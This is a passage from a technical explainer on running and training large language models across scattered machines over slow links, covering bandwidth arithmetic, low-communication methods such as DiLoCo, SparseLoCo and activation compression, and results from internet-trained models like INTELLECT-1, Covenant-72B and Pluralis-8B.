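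- At 15,000 tokens per second, each server performs 3.75 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Eight H100s can reach about 1.6 × 10^16 at 8 bits, so the chips run at 20 to 25 percent of their capacity.

Wijk called a 1 GB per second link "sort of borderline" for this purpose. The result is wasteful, but 15,000 tokens per second is still 1.3 billion a day.

Recent models differ from these assumptions in ways that can lower or raise chip use. Kimi K3 uses only about one in 27 of its parameters for each token, compared with one in four for the 10-trillion-parameter model. If the larger model were as sparse as K3, the link would still carry 15,000 tokens per second, but the chips would run at under 4 percent of capacity. But K3's activation vectors have only 7,168 numbers. If sending one vector of 8-bit numbers per token were enough, the same calculation for K3 on three H100 servers would give about 70,000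 tokens per second, with the chips at 31 percent of capacity.

The assumed link is also about 120 times as fast as the median American home upload speed. At home speeds, the 10-trillion-parameter model could generate at most 260 tokens per second across all twenty servers. The estimate therefore applies to servers in commercial data centres or offices with very good connections, and much less to machines in homes.

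The estimate is more optimistic than it looks because of latency. Twenty hops of 35 milliseconds take 0.7 seconds, so each conversation receives fewer than one and a half tokens per second. To reach 15,000 in total, the servers would have to handle more than 10,000 conversations at once. Each conversation needs its own memory, and the 2.8 terabytes left over would give each about 270 megabytes. That would be enough for 57 tokens in a model designed like OPT-175B, though newer designs store far less per token. Servers in the same city, with hops of a few milliseconds, would need only a tenth as many conversations.

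### What scattered copies lose

Even a copy that fits on one machine runs less efficiently alone than as part of a large service. To produce one token, a chip has to read all the active weights from its memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, whose active weights take up about 21 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, so a single user could receive at most about 3,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the chips would use less than 1 percent of their arithmetic capacity, because they would spend nearly all their time reading weights.

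Batching avoids this waste. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to many requests together, so the second request in a batch adds much less processing time than the first. A large service always has enough requests to fill its batches. A scattered copy may have only a few, unless its operator has many tasks of its own to run at once.

Sparse models need especially large batches. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so the average expert receives one token in 56, and giving each expert an average of 100 tokens takes a batch of 5,600. Large providers reach that size by pooling requests and spreading the experts across many servers with fast links between them. Their inference clusters therefore use some of the same equipment as training clusters, but to lower the cost per token. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) likewise treats the memory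 that very large models need to answer even one prompt as an economic problem, because it raises the price per token.

Long conversations also take up memory. In OPT-175B, the stored results for 2,048 tokens occupy 9.6 GB, so eight such conversations would nearly fill an H100. Newer designs need much less. In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers use a form of attention whose stored results keep growing with the text. Even so, the 2.5-bit version of K3 on one H200 server has room for only about 700,000 of the million tokens the model supports. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on input length.

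Unreliable hosts hardly matter when each one holds a whole copy of the model, because users of a failed copy can move to another. But a copy split across twenty hosts needs all of them online at once, which happens only 36 percent of the time if each host is online 95 percent of the time and failures are independent. Petals deals with this by keeping every block of layers on several hosts, so the network as a whole needs several times the memory of a single copy.

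The total power use of very many copies is also noticeable. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on three H100 servers draws up to 31 kilowatts, about as much as 24 households, which is normal for an office building or a rented corner of a data centre. Ten thousand such copies would draw about 300 megawatts, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the Google site in Omaha, although no single location would have to draw much of it.

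Running a whole copy of the model on each machine adds little network traffic, but splitting a copy across machines can add a great deal. In Wijk's example, each server would send about half a gigabyte per second to the next one, or 42 terabytes a day, for as long as the model ran. The median American home connection could upload less than one terabyte a day, and an internet provider could easily notice a customer who sent so much to the same address every day.

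## How do low-communication methods cut the traffic?

In data-parallel training, the total traffic is the size of each message multiplied by the number of synchronizations. Low-communication methods reduce one or both. Related methods let the chips keep computing while data travels, or shrink the activations that pass between machines holding different layers of a model. Unlike ordinary data parallelism, these methods don't reproduce the result of training on one machine, so each may lower the quality of the finished model.

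### Local SGD

The simplest method is to synchronize less often. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the most basic update rule: it multiplies the gradient g by a small number γ, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights θ. In local SGD, R replicas start from the same weights, and each takes H steps on its own data:

θ_r ← θ_r − γ g_r

The replicas then average their weights, θ ← (1/R) Σ θ_r, and continue from the average. With H = 1 this is ordinary data parallelism, because averaging the weights after one step has the same effect as averaging the gradients before it. With a larger H, the replicas' weights diverge between synchronizations, so each replica computes its gradients at slightly different weights.

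*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that local SGD makes as much progress per gradient as the ordinary method on convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the best solution. Local SGD can reduce the number of synchronizations in a run of T steps by a factor of up to √T, so a run of 10,000 steps might need only about 100 synchronizations. The proof doesn't cover language model training, which isn't a convex problem, and most later work still synchronized at least every 20 steps.

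### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, stretched the interval to 500 steps. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has an inner optimizer that trains each replica and an outer optimizer that combines the results. One round goes as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the shared weights θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, the usual update rule for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale that weight's step. The replicas never send these averages to one another.
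3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δ_r = θ − θ_r. This difference is called a pseudo-gradient, because the outer optimizer treats it as if it were a gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (1/R) Σ Δ_r. This is the only step that needs communication between replicas.
5. The outer optimizer updates its momentum m and then the shared weights:

m ← βm + Δ
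θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α is the outer learning rate and β sets how long the momentum lasts. With α = 1 and β = 0, the last line averages the replicas' weights, as in local SGD.

Momentum adds up the pseudo-gradients of past rounds, with less weight on older ones. With β = 0.9, movement that repeats in every round eventually produces a step ten times as large as it would without momentum, while movement that flips direction every round produces a step only about 1.5 times as large. Replicas that train separately for hundreds of steps accumulate a lot of movement specific to their own data. Averaging cancels some of it within a round, and momentum amplifies most the movement that persists across rounds.

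Experiments support this step better than theory does. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the outer momentum raised a model's loss from 2.760 to 2.868. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) notes that the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. Yet it found that the outer step lowered the loss by up to 0.4 percent even with a single replica, with nothing to average.

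DiLoCo's first test used a 150-million-parameter model and eight replicas. Each replica started from a partly trained model and took 64,000 steps, synchronizing with the others only 128 times. The result was a perplexity of 15.02 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of computation and 500 times the communication. That comparison favors DiLoCo, because the ordinary run used a batch eight times the normal size. Spending the same computation on eight times as many steps at the normal batch size gave 14.72, but took eight times as long.

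How large H can be depends on the training run. Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50. The increase was much larger in a shorter run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that DiLoCo's perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 18.7 with H = 100 and 28.2 with H = 1,000. Charles and colleagues found that larger models lose less from long intervals.

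The best interval also changes during training. As the learning rate falls, the replicas move less with each step and can go longer without synchronizing. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the replicas moved in each round and how much of that movement remained after averaging, then used both to set the next interval. This took 27 percent fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo with no loss of quality.

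Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) reproduced the method in *OpenDiLoCo* and used it to train a model across three countries on two continents, with the chips computing 90 to 95 percent of the time.

Synchronizing less often is not enough to train a very large model over home connections. Charles and colleagues used simulations to estimate the bandwidth that Llama 3 405B would need between sites for the chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needs 126.5 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needs 2 gigabits per second when it synchronizes every 100 steps, and 0.7 when it synchronizes every 300. Even 0.7 gigabits per second is ten times the median American home upload speed.

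### Sending fewer bits

Quantization, which the previous section described for stored weights, also works for messages. Jaghouar and colleagues exchanged pseudo-gradients at 16 bits instead of 32 without any loss of quality, and later projects used 8 and 4 bits. Sarfi and colleagues used 2 bits by sorting the numbers into four bins and sending each number's bin, along with a short table of each bin's average value.

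Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out. In top-k sparsification, a replica sends only the k largest entries, together with their positions. Dropping the rest for good would lose information, so replicas usually add error feedback. Each one keeps a buffer e of what it has not yet sent:

e ← βe + Δ_r
message = Q(Top-k(e))
e ← e − message

Q stands for quantization. Suppose an entry must reach 1.0 to be among the largest, and a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round. With β = 0.95, the weight's entry in the buffer grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the replica sends it in the fourth round. Without the buffer, small but steady changes like this one would never be sent.

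*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to ordinary training, where workers synchronize at every step. Each worker adds its gradients to its own momentum buffer and splits the buffer into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers. It then transforms each block with a discrete cosine transform, the same operation JPEG uses to concentrate an image's information in a few numbers. The worker sends the k largest results from each block and subtracts them from its momentum, so the momentum buffer also serves as the error-feedback buffer. Without the subtraction, the workers keep sending nearly the same entries and the model learns poorly.

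For a model with about a billion parameters, DeMo with k = 16 sent 55 megabytes per step, compared with 2,417 for AdamW, and the DeMo-trained model scored slightly higher on standard tests. At the same number of bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would need to send over 3 gigabytes per step, which would take more than four minutes at 100 megabits per second. A model of that size needs messages that are both smaller and less frequent.

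Sarfi and colleagues got poor results when they simply added top-k sparsification to DiLoCo. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and relies on the error-feedback buffer instead. They had found that each replica could keep its own outer momentum without changing the result, and that removing the largest 25 percent of its entries after every round barely mattered (a loss of 2.761 instead of 2.760). An error-feedback buffer is almost the same as this trimmed momentum, because it is a decaying sum of past pseudo-gradients with the largest entries removed.

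The table shows the results for a 512-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. The percentages are the share of entries sent, and the last column is message size multiplied by the number of synchronizations.

| Method | Loss | One message | Synchronizations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
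| DeMo, 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. DeMo did clearly worse than AdamW here, although Peng and colleagues had found the two about equal. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues mostly used recommended settings for their AdamW baseline in their main runs instead of searching for the best ones. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the later use of SparseLoCo at a much larger scale, to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

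### A 70-billion-parameter model at 100 megabits per second

A pseudo-gradient for 70 billion parameters at 32 bits is 2.24 × 10^12 bits. Over a link of 100 megabits per second, somewhat faster than a typical American home upload:

- Uncompressed, it takes 22,400 seconds, or 6.2 hours, each way.
- Compressed 150 times, it takes about 2.5 minutes. Measured against 32-bit numbers, the two SparseLoCo settings in the table compress about 120 and 380 times.
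- With one synchronization every 30 steps, that averages 5 seconds per step.

Five seconds matters less when each step takes longer. Suppose there are eight replicas, each on two H100 servers, sharing batches of 4 million tokens. At 40 percent of peak speed, a step takes about 33 seconds and 30 steps take 16 minutes, so uploading adds about 15 percent. These 128 chips would need four and a half months to repeat Chinchilla's training. At sites that compute more slowly, each synchronization takes a smaller share of the total time.

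Downloading is harder than uploading. Ordinary gradients can be added together on the way, so their sum is no bigger than a single message. But sparse messages contain different entries, so the sum of eight can be up to eight times as large as one message. If each replica downloads the other seven messages, that takes 17 minutes at 100 megabits per second, or 5.5 minutes at the median American download speed. With 100 replicas, it would take four hours at 100 megabits per second. A large network would have to synchronize less often, or have a server compress the sum before sending it back.

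### Hiding the wait

DiLoCo leaves the link idle for H steps and then sends everything at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the weights into P fragments. Each fragment p has its own offset t_p in the cycle and synchronizes only at steps t where t mod H = t_p. Every fragment still synchronizes once every H steps, so the total traffic is the same, but the peak is about P times lower.

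The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. They send the fragment's pseudo-gradients at step t and apply the average τ steps later, which makes little difference to the model if τ is small. Epoch AI estimates that these methods together cut traffic by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism when the messages also use 4-bit numbers.

Longer delays are riskier, especially with many replicas. *LACCO* (2026) compares several ways of overlapping communication with computing, using a 134-million-parameter model and H = 30. With 16 replicas, plain DiLoCo, which waits for communication to finish, reached a loss of 3.143. In a variant called Eager DiLoCo, each replica relies partly on its own pseudo-gradient until the average arrives. This works well with two replicas, because each pseudo-gradient makes up half of the average. With 16, each makes up only a sixteenth,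 and the loss rose to 3.445. LACCO's own method, which applies the same updates to every replica, reached 3.154, so at least at this small scale, replicas can avoid the wait with less than a 1 percent increase in loss.

### Missing and mismatched machines

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps all replicas in step, so one slow or broken replica delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement:

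- Each replica, called a learner, trains at its own pace and never waits for the others.
- A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. It needs no AI chips. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, which can be just one, and then allows a short grace period for others to join.
- The syncer weights each contribution by tokens × (tokens / steps), counted since the learner last received that fragment. A learner that processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much.
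- The syncer applies the outer step and sends out the new fragment, and each learner overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives. A learner that has been offline for long first copies the current state from another.

The grace period mattered in a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, which left the slowest learners 18 percent behind the fastest, and added further random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks. When it went ahead with the first learner to report, the chips were always busy, but the score fell to 51.4. With a grace period, the chips were always busy and the score was 55.3.

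The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each broke down once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88 percent of the chip time went to useful work, compared with 58 percent for data-parallel training that could drop its broken parts and continue. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. In failure-free tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training.

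Learners can also join for part of a run. In a test with four permanent learners and twelve more that came and went, training took 62 percent of the usual time. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80 percent. Google DeepMind (2026) announced that a training run with the system was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. But the design needs a syncer that stays online and learners whose reports can be trusted, so it suits one company's data centres better than a network of computers run by strangers.

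### Splitting the model over slow links

In all of these methods, each replica has to hold the whole model. For 70 billion parameters, the weights, the gradients and AdamW's running averages (kept at 32 bits) take 840 GB, more than an H100 server has. *Lordo* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) compressed the running averages, which reduced both their memory and the communication by roughly a factor of ten, but each replica still has to hold all the weights. In models of up to 720 million parameters, perplexity stayed within 1 percent of the same optimizer with ordinary synchronization.

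Participants with smaller machines can instead form a pipeline over the internet, with each machine holding some of the layers. This gets easier as models grow, because of what *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) calls the square-cube law. As with the matrix multiplications inside a data centre, computing grows with the cube of a layer's width and the data sent only with the square, so doubling the width doubles the computing for each number sent. SWARM found that some larger models could train at full speed with hundreds of megabits per second. Tensor parallelism follows the same law, but at 500 megabits per second it would be practical only for layers more than 65,000 numbers wide, eight times the width of a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

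Even a training pipeline sends too much data for a 100-megabit-per-second link to keep its GPUs busy. If a 70-billion-parameter model is split into four stages, each stage does about 10^11 FLOP per training token. For each token, a middle stage sends 8,192 activations forward and 8,192 gradient values back, a total of 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per value. The link can carry about 380 tokens' worth of this data per second, enough to keep one H100 busy a tenth of the time.

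Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, explain that when replicas average their gradients, the errors partly cancel, but an error in an activation passes through every later layer.

Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, avoid most of these errors by changing the model itself. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the activation vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds something to it. Their method restricts what the layers can add to a small set of k directions, the columns of a matrix U. If X is the activation and E the part of the embedding that lies outside those directions, the sender transmits

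Z = (X − E)U,

which has k numbers per token instead of d. The receiver looks up E from the token itself and recovers X = ZUᵀ + E. Gradients travel back through the same U. Ramasinghe and colleagues, who work at the company Pluralis Research, compressed this traffic up to 100 times. They trained billion-parameter models over connections of 80 megabits per second and found that training converged as well as in a data centre with 100-gigabit links.

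A later paper, *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), combined subspace compression with SparseLoCo in a 512-million-parameter model. For the same number of training tokens, compressing activations by a factor of 8 raised the loss by 3.8 percent, and compressing them by a factor of about 100 raised it by 8.1 percent. When half of the replicas had fast internal links and skipped the compression, the increases were 3.3 and 7.4 percent.

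Obeidi and colleagues also simulated a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages, with activations compressed eightfold. They found that links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second could keep the chips computing over 97 percent of the time. By the calculation above, a gigabit link would support about eight H100s per stage at that level of compression, but a 100-megabit link would support less than one.

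Janson and colleagues reduced the loss by letting the model learn a separate set of directions for each boundary between stages and adjust that set at every step. At 16-fold compression, the loss of their 150-million-parameter model stayed within about 0.08 of the loss without compression. Across models of up to a billion parameters, scores on standard tests stayed within 1 percent of those from uncompressed training.

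### What each added replica costs

Adding replicas makes the model worse if the total training data stays the same. Charles and colleagues measured this with H = 30, tuning the settings separately for each case. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism.

| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
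| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty is smaller for larger models, at least up to this size. With four replicas, it was 0.18 percent at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent at 10 billion, so it may have stopped shrinking. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for those two models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, which may also explain the rise. One advantage of using more replicas was that a run could finish in fewer steps, because the best batch size grew with the number of replicas and was about twice as large for eight as for one.

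Loss falls so slowly with scale that even these small percentages represent a lot of computing. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that going from one replica to eight raises loss as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The figure depends on model size. In Charles and colleagues' fit for ordinary training, loss falls with the 0.095th power of model size, or roughly the 0.048th power of compute. By that rule, using eight replicas is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.25 at 2.4 billion. The 3.8 percent penalty for eightfold activation compression is likewise equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 2.2.

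Epoch AI extended its estimate to 10,000 nodes by assuming another factor of 1.5 in compute for every eightfold increase in nodes, which gives a total factor of 6. More recent results suggest that this is too optimistic for standard DiLoCo and perhaps too pessimistic for newer versions. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96 replicas. With AdamW and eight replicas, the loss was 1.7 percent higher than in ordinary training, as Charles and colleagues had found at a similar size. With 96 replicas, it was 12 percent higher. By the same conversion, that is a factor of about ten in compute, compared with 2.4 under Epoch AI's assumption.

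Belilovsky and colleagues found that most of this damage appears even when replicas synchronize after every step, so the usual explanation, that replicas drift apart between synchronizations, can't be the main cause. AdamW rescales each replica's gradient before the replicas average, which gives a different result from averaging first. For example, if an optimizer keeps only the sign of each gradient, and two replicas have gradients of +3 and −1 for some weight, averaging first gives +1, so the weight moves. Taking the signs first gives +1 and −1, which cancel. As the number of replicas grows, each one gets a smaller share of the batch and a noisier gradient, so updates cancel more often.

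The remedy was an inner optimizer that spreads the noise evenly over all directions, so that no direction dominates the average. Muon does this partly, by giving all the main directions of a weight matrix's update the same strength. SOAP and SPlus go further, using past gradients to find directions in which the noise is roughly independent, then evening out the update along them. With 96 replicas and H = 30, the results were:

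| Inner optimizer | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, 96 replicas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | +12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | +7.7% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | +4.4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | +2.1% |

With SPlus, 96 loosely connected replicas came within 1 percent of ordinary AdamW training. They did 3.9 percent worse than the best ordinary run, which used SOAP and is a fairer comparison. That gap corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in compute, much smaller than AdamW's factor of ten, although the conversion is rough because it comes from a different set of models.

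The test was also hard, because each of the 96 replicas had only about ten text sequences per step. Larger runs use larger batches, so each replica would process more sequences. The penalty was also smaller for all four optimizers at 512 million parameters than at 178 million. Nobody has measured the penalty for hundreds of replicas at the scale of a leading model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) bases its estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, and extrapolates to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas.

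## What has been trained over the internet so far?

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model finished in early 2026, appears to be the largest that anyone has trained over ordinary internet connections. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little less than Chinchilla in 2022 and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

Training "across several sites" can mean three things. A company may join its own data centres with dedicated fibre, a group may pool rented servers that communicate over the public internet, or volunteers may contribute their home computers. The fastest of these links carries nearly a million times as much data as a typical home upload, so success in one setting is weak evidence for success in the others.

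### Data centres joined by fast links

Large companies already train models across multiple sites. Google trained Gemini at several sites, each with several clusters, according to *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, on 3,072 chips in one data centre, then repeated the run with the chips split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run kept over 96 percent of the original speed.

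The links behind such runs are expensive. Microsoft added about 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States in a year while building a private network between its AI campuses, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Internet2's *Building hyperscale infrastructure for AI research* describes a dedicated connection of 57.6 terabits per second between two data centres 300 kilometres apart. That link would carry the 140 GB gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model in a fiftieth of a second, compared with four and a half hours to upload it from a typical American home.

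A much slower dedicated link, at 25 gigabits per second, would take 45 seconds to send the same gradient. That is too long to wait at every step but acceptable for a method that synchronizes every few dozen steps. Even this link would be more than 350 times as fast as the median American home upload.

### Rented servers on ordinary connections

Models trained over the public internet are much smaller. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on servers with eight data-centre chips each, while Pluralis Research designed its Pluralis-8B training run for single graphics cards.

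| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | November 2024 | Early 2026 | June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Hardware at one time | Up to 14 servers of 8 H100s | Typically up to 20 servers of 8 B200s | About 60 outside machines and 44 of Pluralis's own |
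| Link speed | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up | 0.2 to 7.7 Gbps down |
| Time spent computing | 83 to 96% | 94.5% | 54% |

Jaghouar and colleagues reported that Prime Intellect had first tested its OpenDiLoCo software on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using four workers that computed for about 67 minutes between exchanges. INTELLECT-1 was nine times as large. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers to its training, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia.

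*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run in which the servers worked alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then averaged their results. The averaging took a median of 103 seconds among servers in the United States, over six minutes when Europe was included, and nearly eight minutes with Asia as well, so the share of time spent computing fell from 96 percent to 86 and then 83.

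Fast connections could also slow down suddenly for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the links and rearranging the ring of servers to make its slowest link as fast as possible. When a new server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. The run could continue after losing a server or two, but when four out of twelve dropped out at once, the engineers went back to a saved copy.

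The run took 42 days. A thousand H100s in one place, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would have finished in less than two days, mainly because that is many more GPUs than the run used.

INTELLECT-1 can be compared with two of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters. All three were trained on a trillion tokens, the smaller LLaMA with slightly less compute than INTELLECT-1 and the larger with slightly more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent, the smaller LLaMA 35.1 and the larger 46.9. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, INTELLECT-1 scored 72 percent and the LLaMA models 78 and 81. These results suggest some loss of quality, although the training data also differed. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favourably, placing it level with a small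 coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family that was trained with a similar amount of compute.

Nous Research attempted a larger model, Consilience 40B, with its DeMo method. Training it on 1.2 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. The *Covenant-72B* report tested Consilience 40B, INTELLECT-1 and several centrally trained models under the same conditions. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

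| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| K2 | Data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
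| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

A large FLOP total doesn't guarantee a correspondingly good model. Consilience did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers, and INTELLECT-1, trained with about a fifth of the compute, beat it on all seven tests in the comparison. Possible reasons are that the tested version of Consilience came from the first run of a project that was still under way, that its training text included other languages and code, and that DeMo itself may have reduced quality.

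Covenant-72B did much better. Its closest match is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, trained with about 15 percent more compute. Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and lower on four. After both models were fine-tuned for conversation, Covenant-72B was better at competition math and following instructions, but clearly worse at grade-school math (64 percent against 79) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55 against 70).

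This comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the training data also differed. Covenant AI ended its run with a small, high-quality mixture that was about a quarter instruction data, which may have helped the model with exam questions. But the result makes it hard to argue that low-communication training works only for small models.

### Paying strangers to train a model

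Covenant AI also let anyone with suitable hardware join its run, while Prime Intellect and Nous Research had chosen their participants. Covenant AI coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency.

Each server trained for 20 minutes, compressed its update by a factor of more than 146 and uploaded it to commercial cloud storage. The other servers then downloaded it. This exchange took about 70 seconds, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

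Because anyone could join, some participants might try to collect the reward for useless updates. A program called a validator applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether each one reduced the loss. It also checked whether an update reduced the loss more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which exposes participants who copy someone else's work. The developers scaled down unusually large updates so that none could dominate the average.

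At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, about 24 submitted an update each round, and the validator accepted 17. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similarly open network that trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which the next section covers.

Covenant's results suggest that hardware has replaced bandwidth as the main obstacle, at least at this size. Epoch AI had calculated that better compression would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, trained with 64 times the compute. Covenant AI trained a model about that large on barely more text than INTELLECT-1, so it used only eight times the compute. Its servers spent nearly all their time computing, and the developers had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned. Participants needed eight B200s, which excluded almost everyone except companies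 and people who could rent such a server.

### The 107-billion-parameter claim

When Covenant-72B attracted attention in March 2026, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had already trained a larger decentralized model, DiLoCoX-107B, in July 2025. The paper it refers to describes something more limited.

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran their experiment on 160 A800 chips, the Chinese-market version of an older NVIDIA chip, and used software to limit their connections to 1 gigabit per second, imitating a slow network. They trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small research collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss reached 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Pluralis-8B ended at 2.41, although on different text.

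DiLoCoX was therefore a test of whether a model of this size could train over slow links. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as ordinary data parallelism on the same links, but at that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. 0G Labs announced that it had begun to retrain the model publicly and would release the weights when it finished.

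### From servers to gaming cards

Most people's computers can't hold a copy of even a 10-billion-parameter model during training. Pluralis Research therefore splits the model by layers and uses the activation compression described earlier.

Pluralis' first public run, Node-0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, some of them on connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. According to Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, machines with the same layers often failed to combine their updates, and in some cases a machine reached only 10 percent of its peers. The engineers let training continue and periodically averaged some of the weights to stop the copies from drifting apart. The system also gave each new machine work immediately to see how fast it was, so a stream of slow machines joining and leaving held up the rest. The engineers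 solved this by moving newcomers to the back of the queue.

For Pluralis-8B, the company set stricter entry requirements. A machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a latency of 80 milliseconds or less. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 outside machines took part over 40 days. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures, but throughput stayed around 170,000 tokens per second for most of the run.

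The cards were busy about 54 percent of the time on average. In the middle stages of the model, where all the outside machines worked, the figure was between 42 and 50 percent. Per unit of rated speed, the system processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

The quality is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues found that the training loss was slightly higher than in a central run, but both runs used the same compression of activations, so the comparison measures only the effect of unreliable machines and connections. In the experiments by Obeidi and colleagues described earlier, compression of about this strength raised the loss of a much smaller model by 8 percent. Pluralis also stopped the run after 60,000 of the 154,900 steps planned in its learning-rate schedule, before the small final updates that usually improve a model.

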